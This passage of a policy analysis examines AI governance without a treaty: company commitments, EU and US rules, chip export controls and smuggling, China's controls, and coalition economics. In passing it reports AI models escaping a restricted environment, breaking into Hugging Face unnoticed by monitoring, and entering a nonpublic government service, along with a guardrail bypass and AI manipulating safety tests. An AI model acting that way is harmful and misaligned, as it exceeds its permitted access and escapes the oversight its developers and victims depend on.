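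OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Its own conduct is better evidence of restraint. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted environment.

None of these commitments binds a company in law by itself. They differ in how much has happened already.

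| Commitment | Carried out by early December 2026 | Still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement, July | Staff signed it | Their employers |
| Amodei's plan, September | Evaluators have started work at Anthropic | Rival companies, the US government and China |
| White House accord, September | Six companies signed | Each company carrying it out, with no public inspector |
| Anthropic's measures, November | The training delay, the release pause and staff transfers | Anthropic's own judgment about when to stop |
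| OpenAI's capability limits, November | A proposal | Agreement on a measure, a first limit, an inspector and a penalty |

Amodei does not think the voluntary measures are enough. He wants a federal law that would require risk assessments, government-approved testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. He also wants limits on how quickly AI can improve itself and on the pace of the whole industry. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* his argument that even if most companies operated safely, a single one that did not could endanger everyone. He would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones in most areas. Unlike David Sacks, he wants regulation in addition to product liability.

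### How national rules reach abroad

The EU can control who sells to about 450 million Europeans, even though it cannot inspect a data center in Texas at will. Its rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Companies often adopt European rules worldwide because one set of procedures is cheaper than two, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect."

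A company could instead make a separate European version or leave Europe, and people elsewhere would then gain little. The choice probably depends on the rule. A developer trains a model once, so it has little reason to protect only the European copy from theft or test only that copy for dangerous capabilities. But it can easily switch on a content filter only for European users.

The size of the penalty matters too. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. A violation in California would cost at most $1 million, or 0.002 percent of revenue. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed federal penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation that lasts a year. A recall that shut a company out of the European market could hurt it more than any of these fines, but it would also take useful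 tools away from European businesses, so companies may doubt that the Commission would order one.

### Where the baseline is weak

Regulators cannot put much pressure on a developer by restricting access to a market it does not need. A strict national rule can then cause leakage, in which the restricted activity moves to places or actors that the rule does not cover. For example, if a rule prevented ten dangerous training runs in one country but led developers elsewhere to carry out four extra runs, the world would have six fewer runs.

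Voluntary restraint can cause leakage in the same way, because customers can turn to Anthropic's competitors while it delays its next model. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process he wants to slow down. To address leakage abroad, Amodei proposes combining domestic regulation with export controls on chips and better protection against theft.

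Another gap is in the oversight of models that companies use internally. A company may use its strongest model in research for months before selling it, and the July attack showed that such a model can harm outsiders during that time. California's summaries give officials some information, but the companies write them. Few existing rules go nearly as far as Amodei's proposed law, which would require a risk assessment whenever a company began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block either step.

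Enforcement is uneven even within one law. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities must enforce much of the rest of the AI Act. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the delay lasts until August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The postponement doesn't change the rules for general-purpose models, but it shows that lawmakers can weaken an enacted law before it takes effect.

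Later governments can reverse national rules, as Trump did with Biden's order, or strengthen them. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected Trump to veto any regulation they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might cooperate. A forecast of the baseline should therefore cover a range of outcomes, including a strong federal law and a successful attempt to override the states.

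Governments can abandon treaties too, so the risk of reversal is not automatically a reason to prefer one. But withdrawing from a treaty usually requires formal notice, which gives the other members time to respond, while a president can revoke an executive order immediately.

### What this means for each side

Skeptics are right that much would remain in place without a treaty, but much of it is government regulation, which many of them oppose. Someone who wants Congress to override SB 53 cannot also cite it as a reason a treaty is unnecessary. For that person, the fair comparison would be between the treaty and a world with neither the treaty nor SB 53.

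It is also unclear how much of the companies' recent restraint came from the market. Anthropic announced its delay while the AI Office and the FTC were asking questions, and weeks after an election in which, according to Parthasarathy, voters showed they were unhappy about AI. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision, and he might have made it in calmer times too. But a skeptic who expects such restraint to continue with less government pressure would need other evidence.

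Advocates of a treaty have to compare it with the rules that would exist without one. European law already requires developers of the most capable models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents. A treaty that only repeated these duties would make them harder to repeal but would otherwise change little for American companies that sell in Europe. It would add more if it covered models used only inside companies and developers who can do without the European market, but those provisions would be the hardest to negotiate and verify.

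Many advocates want strong national laws as well as a treaty. The more they succeed at home, the less a treaty would add there. If Congress passed a law based on Amodei's five principles and the government enforced it well, most of a treaty's remaining value would come from changing how developers in China and other countries behave.

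## Export controls without a treaty

The United States already limits Chinese AI developers without a treaty. Training and running frontier AI takes huge numbers of specialized chips, and the best ones come from Nvidia, an American company that has them made in Taiwan. American export controls restrict sales to China of these chips and the tools for making them. Since November 2026, they have also restricted renting the chips to Chinese companies in other countries. Analysts disagree about whether the controls make the no-treaty baseline safer.

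### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, rates chips by their total processing performance. This is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit of computing power, scores about 15,800. Anyone sending a powerful AI chip to China needs a license from BIS, which usually applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to.

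BIS relaxed this policy for some chips in January 2026. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), it reviews exports of Nvidia's H200 and other chips that score below 21,000 and have limited memory bandwidth case by case. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that China will receive at most half as many of the chips as American customers do. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

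The controls also depend on other countries. The machines that print the most advanced chips come only from ASML, a Dutch company, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need comes from South Korea. The United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, but its officials cannot easily inspect a factory in Korea or a warehouse in Malaysia. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists abilities that the controls require but do not give officials: checking who uses a chip after its sale, noticing when someone diverts it through a third country, and stopping restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips.

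### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What the US government did | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extended the restrictions to more chips | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the diffusion framework, with worldwide licensing | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Required licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits | Tighter |
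| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the diffusion framework | Looser |
| July 2025 | Lifted the restrictions on the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access and sales to five more countries | Tighter |

The most ambitious of these measures was the diffusion framework, which the Biden administration issued a few days before leaving office. It divided the world into three tiers, and only countries in the top tier would have had unlimited access to the best American chips. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, it also contained a new control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. The Trump administration dropped the framework before companies had to comply, partly, according to Kharon, because downgrading dozens of countries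 to the second tier had done diplomatic damage. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, was struck by how little those countries had bargained over their places and concluded that their diplomats did not grasp the importance of AI.

Without the framework, Chinese companies could again legally rent restricted chips in foreign data centers, as National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* described at the time. BIS closed much of this gap a year and a half later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule, which took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance (roughly 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. In 100 days, that many chips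 could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, or about 2.6% of the 10^26 that triggers California's law.

The rule also requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears that buyers will pass chips on to China. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. The rule formally abolished most of the diffusion framework, including the control on model weights.

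Export controls can also apply to the models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how a company had to restrict foreigners' access to its models in 2026, reportedly because someone had bypassed the safety guardrails and exposed the models' hacking abilities. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on July 1, with tighter guardrails.

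With so many reversals in four years, nobody can forecast the baseline by assuming that the current rules will last.

### What the controls have changed

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, tracks where AI chips end up using customs records and estimates of domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled ones, which puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates China's total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about 14 percent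 of the world total.

The effect of the controls is the difference between these figures and what China would have had without the controls, which is much harder to estimate. China's share of ownership has fallen, but it might have fallen anyway because American companies have spent so heavily on data centers. Epoch AI also estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they may not have been able to afford many more chips even without the controls. However, a shortage of chips also limits what they can earn.

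**Smuggling.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers used two methods. The first was to add up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted, almost 300,000, and then adjust for false allegations and undiscovered cases. Two cases account for most of the reported chips, including one in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The second method was to multiply the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each might sell.

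Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many diverted chips go unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had discovered about a quarter of the total, but allowed for a range from a tenth to four-fifths. Two earlier estimates fall within Epoch AI's range. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated the equivalent of 452,000 H100s through 2025. The three estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

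AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays a more recent and higher figure, a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. This figure measures electricity rather than computing power, so it is hard to compare with the other estimates.

The number of smuggled chips doesn't show how much the export controls reduce supply, because that also depends on how many legal purchases they prevented. If the controls prevented purchases equal to 3 million H100s, 660,000 smuggled H100s replaced 22 percent of the loss. If they prevented purchases equal to only 1 million, the same number of smuggled chips replaced 66 percent.

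Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its most powerful chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. The production figures are forecasts, and a Chinese breakthrough in memory or a large smuggling operation could make them wrong.

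The no-controls case is complicated because different controls have opposite effects on Huawei. The limits on equipment and memory make it harder for Huawei to build chips, while the limits on Nvidia's chips bring it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. A government that wanted to hold Huawei back could therefore restrict the equipment and allow Nvidia to sell its chips.

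Judging by chips alone, one would expect a longer gap between American and Chinese models than the six months Scher and colleagues estimated. If training becomes more efficient as fast as they assume, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power would take nearly two years to match today's best model. This estimate is rough because American companies divide their country's chips among themselves and use many of them to serve customers. Chinese developers also learn from published research and the output of American models, which chip controls don't restrict.

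Some direct evidence indicates that the controls slow Chinese developers down. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of the next model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), however, concludes from an earlier DeepSeek model, trained on Nvidia H800s, that better algorithms can overcome weak hardware. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to meet the 2022 limits, and BIS did not restrict it until a year later, so DeepSeek's success is at least partly evidence that the original limits were too loose.

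Without any controls, the six-month gap might have closed, or Chinese companies might have used their extra chips mostly to serve more customers. I think there is fairly strong evidence that the controls have reduced China's computing power, but only weak evidence that they have left its best models much further behind.

### Whether the controls buy time

Supporters of the controls believe a larger American lead would make AI safer. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. Amodei sees no conflict between coordinating with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls." Holding back a close rival should relieve the pressure to cut corners, which Armstrong and colleagues modeled.

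A lead helps only if the leader uses it to be careful. A six-month lead would be more than four times as long as Anthropic's six-week training delay. But chip controls do not reduce the competitive pressure among the leading American companies, and American officials do not usually describe the lead as time for safety work. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to protect sensitive technology and national security. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race."

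Critics reply that the controls push China to develop its own technology faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised China's costs, but also links the controls to models that need less computing power. These responses are real, but research spending and patents do not guarantee finished chips, and Huawei's small output suggests that China's efforts have not yet made up for the restrictions. American developers can also copy any efficient method that Chinese companies publish and run it on far more hardware.

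Some of this effort would probably have happened anyway. China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before October 2022. According to IFP, another Washington think tank, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and a second weakened Nvidia chip in 2025, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. The United States was willing to sell China the H20 at the time.

### Bargaining power and trust

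China wants better chips, so the United States might offer to relax its export controls in return for an agreement on AI. The controls have already served as leverage at least once. SemiAnalysis reports that when China cut off supplies of rare earth minerals and magnets, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to restore those supplies. The United States used its leverage to get minerals instead of AI safety, and the episode shows that China has leverage too.

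An offer to lift controls works only if the other side believes it. Moolenaar described the most advanced American chips as "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." If Chinese leaders think Congress would keep the controls whatever agreement they signed, they gain nothing by making concessions to get them lifted.

The controls could also make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors who wanted to limit large training runs would need to know where the chips are. A handful of companies have records of legal sales, but those records don't cover smuggled chips, whose owners have good reason to hide them. Beijing could offer an amnesty, since selling such chips is not illegal within China. Still, Leicht expects both powers to resist the outside access that verification requires, because they increasingly see their best models as strategic assets.

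The record on trust is mixed. After President Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to start talks on AI, even though the chip controls were still in force. Within weeks, China proposed new controls of its own. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes Wendy Cutler, a trade expert at the Asia Society, warning that the trade truce was fragile and that the United States might soon retaliate. The United States issued its remote-access rule a month later, though officials may have planned it long before. Controls do not make talks impossible, but nobody knows whether the talks would have gone further without them.

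This disagreement affects estimates of how much a treaty would reduce risk. Suppose that China would sign the invented treaty, which lowers the risk index from 20 to 14, only if the United States lifted its chip controls. If the controls had been lowering the index by 2 points, signing the treaty and lifting them would bring it to 16, a reduction of 4 points instead of 6. If the controls had been raising the index by 2 points, it would fall to 12, a reduction of 8.

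### China's own controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 that companies could not export and 26 that would need a license. The 14 include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defense. Until the government publishes a final list, exporters must register before they export any of the 40 technologies.

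*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article from a Chinese news magazine, lists the draft's thresholds. The draft restricts a model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The ranking test is useful because it does not go out of date as training becomes more efficient, although officials would need an agreed ranking. Agents have separate thresholds, such as the ability to coordinate 60 agents at once or to use 200 outside tools.

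Most ordinary business could continue. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing restricted models overseas but not foreign customers' access to them through APIs. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, including the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, two of the largest Chinese models, with more than 2 trillion parameters each. ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but it is not exempt because its developer has kept it closed.

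The draft rules would have more effect on the sale of companies. In 2025, the Chinese founders of Manus, an AI agent, moved their headquarters to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy the company for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the deal, and by August Manus was independent again. The draft rules would give officials a list of protected technologies to use in the next such case.

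The ministry's spokesperson gave safety as one reason for the revision, saying that the government wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and was willing to work with other countries on these dangers (谢 and 黄's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026)). The prohibited list does include AI that generates malicious code. The spokesperson also said that the revision was routine and aimed at no country, and that every major economy has such controls (央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026)). Protecting Chinese companies from foreign buyers is probably at least as strong a motive as safety, since the draft would let developers publish the weights of many restricted models under an almost automatic license, and anyone in the world could then copy them.

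*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. A treaty could help if it covered the release of dangerous models. China's own export controls might also limit such releases without a treaty. In July 2026, the Trivium China Podcast discussed reports that the Chinese commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about controls that could change how they release model weights.

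### A perfect barrier and a pure provocation

Treaty skeptics idealize export controls when they assume the controls block all access to chips. If China could never obtain enough chips, the United States could set the pace of frontier AI without an agreement. But Chinese companies have smuggled chips, rented them abroad for years and bought weaker ones legally, and Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the American frontier. Closing one route can also move the activity to another. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis' view that the remote-access rule may lead Chinese companies to train more of their models inside China, where American officials would have less visibility. An idealized view of the controls also leaves out their cost. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule appeared.

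Treaty advocates can make the opposite mistake of treating the controls as pure provocation. They may then blame American policy for every Chinese investment in chips and expect the race to ease once the controls end. This makes the baseline look worse than it is, because it ignores the computing power that the controls have kept from Chinese developers. It also overlooks China's own reasons for wanting independence in chips and its own export controls, both of which could outlast any American concession.

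Both sides also need to apply their beliefs about smuggling to the treaty. A skeptic who trusts American officials to find hidden chips without China's help should expect inspectors to find more if China cooperates. An advocate who considers the chip controls hopeless because of smuggling has to explain how inspectors would find the same chips under a treaty that limits computing power, and why Chinese officials would help them.

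## Agreements among only some states

A partial coalition on AI is an agreement that binds only some of the relevant states. It should be easier to negotiate than a worldwide treaty, but its members bear the burden of restraint while outsiders share the resulting safety. Economists call this free-riding. They have studied it mostly in environmental agreements, where one country's pollution cuts also help its neighbors, and their models give a fairly clear account of which coalitions survive.

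### Why stable coalitions tend to be small

No authority can make a sovereign state sign an agreement or stay in one, so a coalition lasts only if it suits its members. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the usual test of stability, which dates from a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining.

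The economist Scott Barrett reached a discouraging result about such coalitions in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and restated it with very little mathematics in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). In one of his examples, each of five identical countries can cut pollution at a cost of 4, which gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. No country would cut alone, because it would pay 4 to receive 3. If all five cut, each pays 4 and receives 15.

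| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 44 |
| 5 | 11 | – | 55 |

Suppose all five countries have joined and one leaves. The other four still gain by cutting, so they continue, and the country that left gets 12 instead of 11. A country also gains by leaving when there are four members (9 instead of 8) or three (6 instead of 5). With two members, a country that left would drop from 2 to 0, because the remaining member would not cut alone. Outsiders would not join those two, since they would get 5 instead of 6. The coalition therefore settles at two members, and the total gain across all five countries is 22 out of a possible 55, an effectiveness score of 0.4.

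In this version of the model, the number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of a cut divided by its benefit. A higher cost makes cooperation less valuable but brings in more countries.

| Cost of a cut | Members | Total gain achieved | Total gain if all five cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 55 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 13 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

When a cut costs 13, cooperation is barely worthwhile and fails if anyone leaves, so everyone stays. When it costs 4, cooperation is still worthwhile for the others if one member leaves, so members are tempted to leave. Barrett concluded that states can sustain full cooperation among many countries only when there is little to gain from it. But the number of members is a poor guide to an agreement's value, since the two-member coalition in the first row gains more than twice as much as the full coalition in the last.

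The members might threaten to abandon the whole agreement if anyone left. A large group would probably not carry out that threat, because if one state left the full coalition of five, each of the other four would give up 8 to punish it. Barrett also found that assuming states always keep their promises hardly helps, since a state can stay out without breaking any.

With only two countries, this difficulty disappears. Neither would cut alone, so a country that left would end the agreement and lose its own benefit. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* also concludes that cooperation among a few countries can bring large gains, though this isn't guaranteed. Its example of success is the four-member North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty.

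*Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) models a climate that may pass a tipping point, and finds that this threat increases free-riding and shrinks stable coalitions. The finding may not apply to AI, because a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, whereas each country adds only a share of the world's emissions. Still, advocates of a treaty need a reason to expect that alarm would lead states to join rather than leave the sacrifice to others.

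### Nordhaus's climate club

Barrett's results change if members can penalize outsiders. He points out that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with nonmembers and has attracted nearly every country. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such penalty.

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) turned the idea into a detailed proposal. Each member of his club would set a minimum price on carbon emissions, for example through a tax, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. The tariff would apply no matter how cleanly the goods were produced, because its purpose would be to make countries join.

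Without penalties, Nordhaus's model gives much the same result as Barrett's. If ten equal countries each counted only the tenth of the damage that fell on them, they would set a tenth of the ideal carbon price. If they formed five pairs, the average price would rise only to a fifth of the ideal.

He then simulated the club in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. In one example, the other high-income countries have joined, the carbon price is $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to join.

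| Tariff on nonmembers | US gain per year if it joins | US gain per year if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 4 percent | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion |

The United States would be $8.2 billion better off staying out if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off joining if there were one. By joining, it would escape the other members' tariffs and profit from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders.

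Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a 3 percent tariff captured all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 percent tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff. With medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff rather than join. Across all combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 percent of cases, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and India in 53 percent.

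These figures describe an idealized club, as Nordhaus acknowledges. His model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he proposes changing international trade law to forbid retaliation. China's decision to cut off rare earth supplies during its dispute with the United States suggests that a real club would face retaliation even if the law forbade it. Anyone who compares an AI club with the baseline should therefore expect fewer members than such a model predicts.

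His $100 result is still a useful warning. A club that required safety tests and incident reports might do more to restrain dangerous development than one that required a complete halt, if the stricter club drove away the states that mattered most. Members also have to be willing to impose the penalty. A small tariff brings money to the countries that charge it, but export controls on chips would be costlier to impose because the sellers lose customers.

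### Which states an AI coalition would need

It doesn't matter which two countries join in Barrett's example, but it matters a great deal for AI because a few companies in two countries do most of the frontier development. The United States has 72 percent of AI computing power and China has about 10 percent, according to Epoch AI, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else.

| Coalition | Most computing power it could cover |
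|---|---|
| The United States and China | 82% |
| Every state except China | 90% |
| Every state except the United States | 28% |
| Every state except the United States and China | 18% |

Computing power is only a rough guide to risk. A coalition of every state except China would cover the most computing power, but it would leave out the closest competitors of the leading American developers. American companies could then follow strict rules only as long as their government was willing to let their lead shrink. An agreement between the United States and China would cover slightly less computing power but nearly all the leading developers.

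Middle powers are states with considerable influence but without the computing power of either superpower. Even if all of them joined a coalition and obeyed its rules, the companies that build the most capable models could carry on as before. Middle powers have more influence as customers and as suppliers of memory and chipmaking equipment. The coalition could therefore work somewhat like a Nordhaus club, making access to its members' products and markets conditional on following safety rules. But members' own companies would lose sales, and either superpower could retaliate against states that depend on it for trade or protection.

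Scher and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about which states matter. In their draft agreement, an Executive Council governs the coalition, and its first members are the United States and China. Other states with significant power over AI development could join later, but the drafters want few decision-makers so that the council can respond quickly.

States might instead form two rival coalitions, one around each leader. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that in Barrett's model, cooperation among many countries still fails with a second agreement. For AI, two blocs would also fail to solve the main problem, competition between the leaders.

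### What the United States and China have agreed

US and Chinese officials discussed AI shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account). The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

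Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the clearest public result was about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the presidents agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. This appears to go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much further, because Bessent spoke once of any military decision and once of major operations only. The narrower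 description could leave out a single drone's choice of target.

| Arrangement | What the two governments agreed to do | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Whether the talks will lead to any shared rules |
| Incident channel, September | Communicate about AI incidents | Who staffs it, which incidents count and what happens after an alert |
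| Military understanding, November | Keep humans involved in military decisions | How each side will carry it out |

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) identified the gaps in the incident channel. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. None of the three arrangements limits what a company may train or release.

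The channel is worthwhile even though it falls short of a treaty, because it requires little and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July, the public waited five days to learn that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have spent those days wondering whether the US government had attacked it.

But American officials would have had little to report for the first three of those days, because OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm. The channel would be of little use unless companies notified their governments quickly. It also covers only the United States and China, so an incident affecting a third country would fall outside it. For example, EconoTimes reports that during an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found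 no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

The governments still describe their aims differently. At Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Calling for cooperation is easy while the United States is refusing, and it does not show that China would accept inspections. Bessent said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

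### Proposals that do not depend on trust

Barrett's two-country case suggests that the United States and China could sustain a deeper agreement out of self-interest. In his model, however, every country can see what the others are doing. An AI developer might hide a violation for months and gain a lead that lasts after its rival finds out. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 2 to each side, as in his example, and that a secret head start is worth 3. Each side would then gain more by violating the agreement, even though doing so ends it.

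*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes an extreme version of this worry. According to this argument, if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a race is inevitable and attempts to cooperate may be dangerously naive. Treaty advocates, who stress that the winner would also be in danger, would answer that restraint is worth more than a head start.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines the same choice for two rival blocs. It concludes that an agreement becomes more stable as it does more to reduce the chance of catastrophe, because the side that abandons it has more to lose. Barrett's finding that larger gains shrink coalitions applies to agreements with more parties, where a state that leaves can still benefit from the others' restraint, whereas leaving a two-party agreement restarts the race. The paper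 also warns that verification alone may not be enough if either bloc believes the other could defect suddenly, so it argues for building guarantees into the chips.

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the risk group of an international body against money laundering, thinks an agreement can work between governments that will never trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes leaving aside surveillance, censorship and military use, where the two countries' interests conflict. The two sides would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems rapidly taking on more of the research that improves AI, or becoming better at manipulating safety tests. When the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work. Wagman accepts that nobody can detect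 every violation. The aim would be to make cheating likely enough to be caught, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

A pause triggered by agreed warning signs would require less of governments than a permanent limit on AI, but it would be hard to put into practice. Some warning signs, such as a sudden rise in the use of chips, may be visible from outside a company. Others appear only in internal records that companies guard closely. American developers are ahead, so they would probably reach most of the agreed thresholds first. If the pause applied only to them, the United States would give up part of its lead. If it applied to both countries, China would have to stop its own companies because of something an American model had done. Negotiators would need to settle which countries the pause covered before the first warning, when neither side knew exactly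 how much it would lose.

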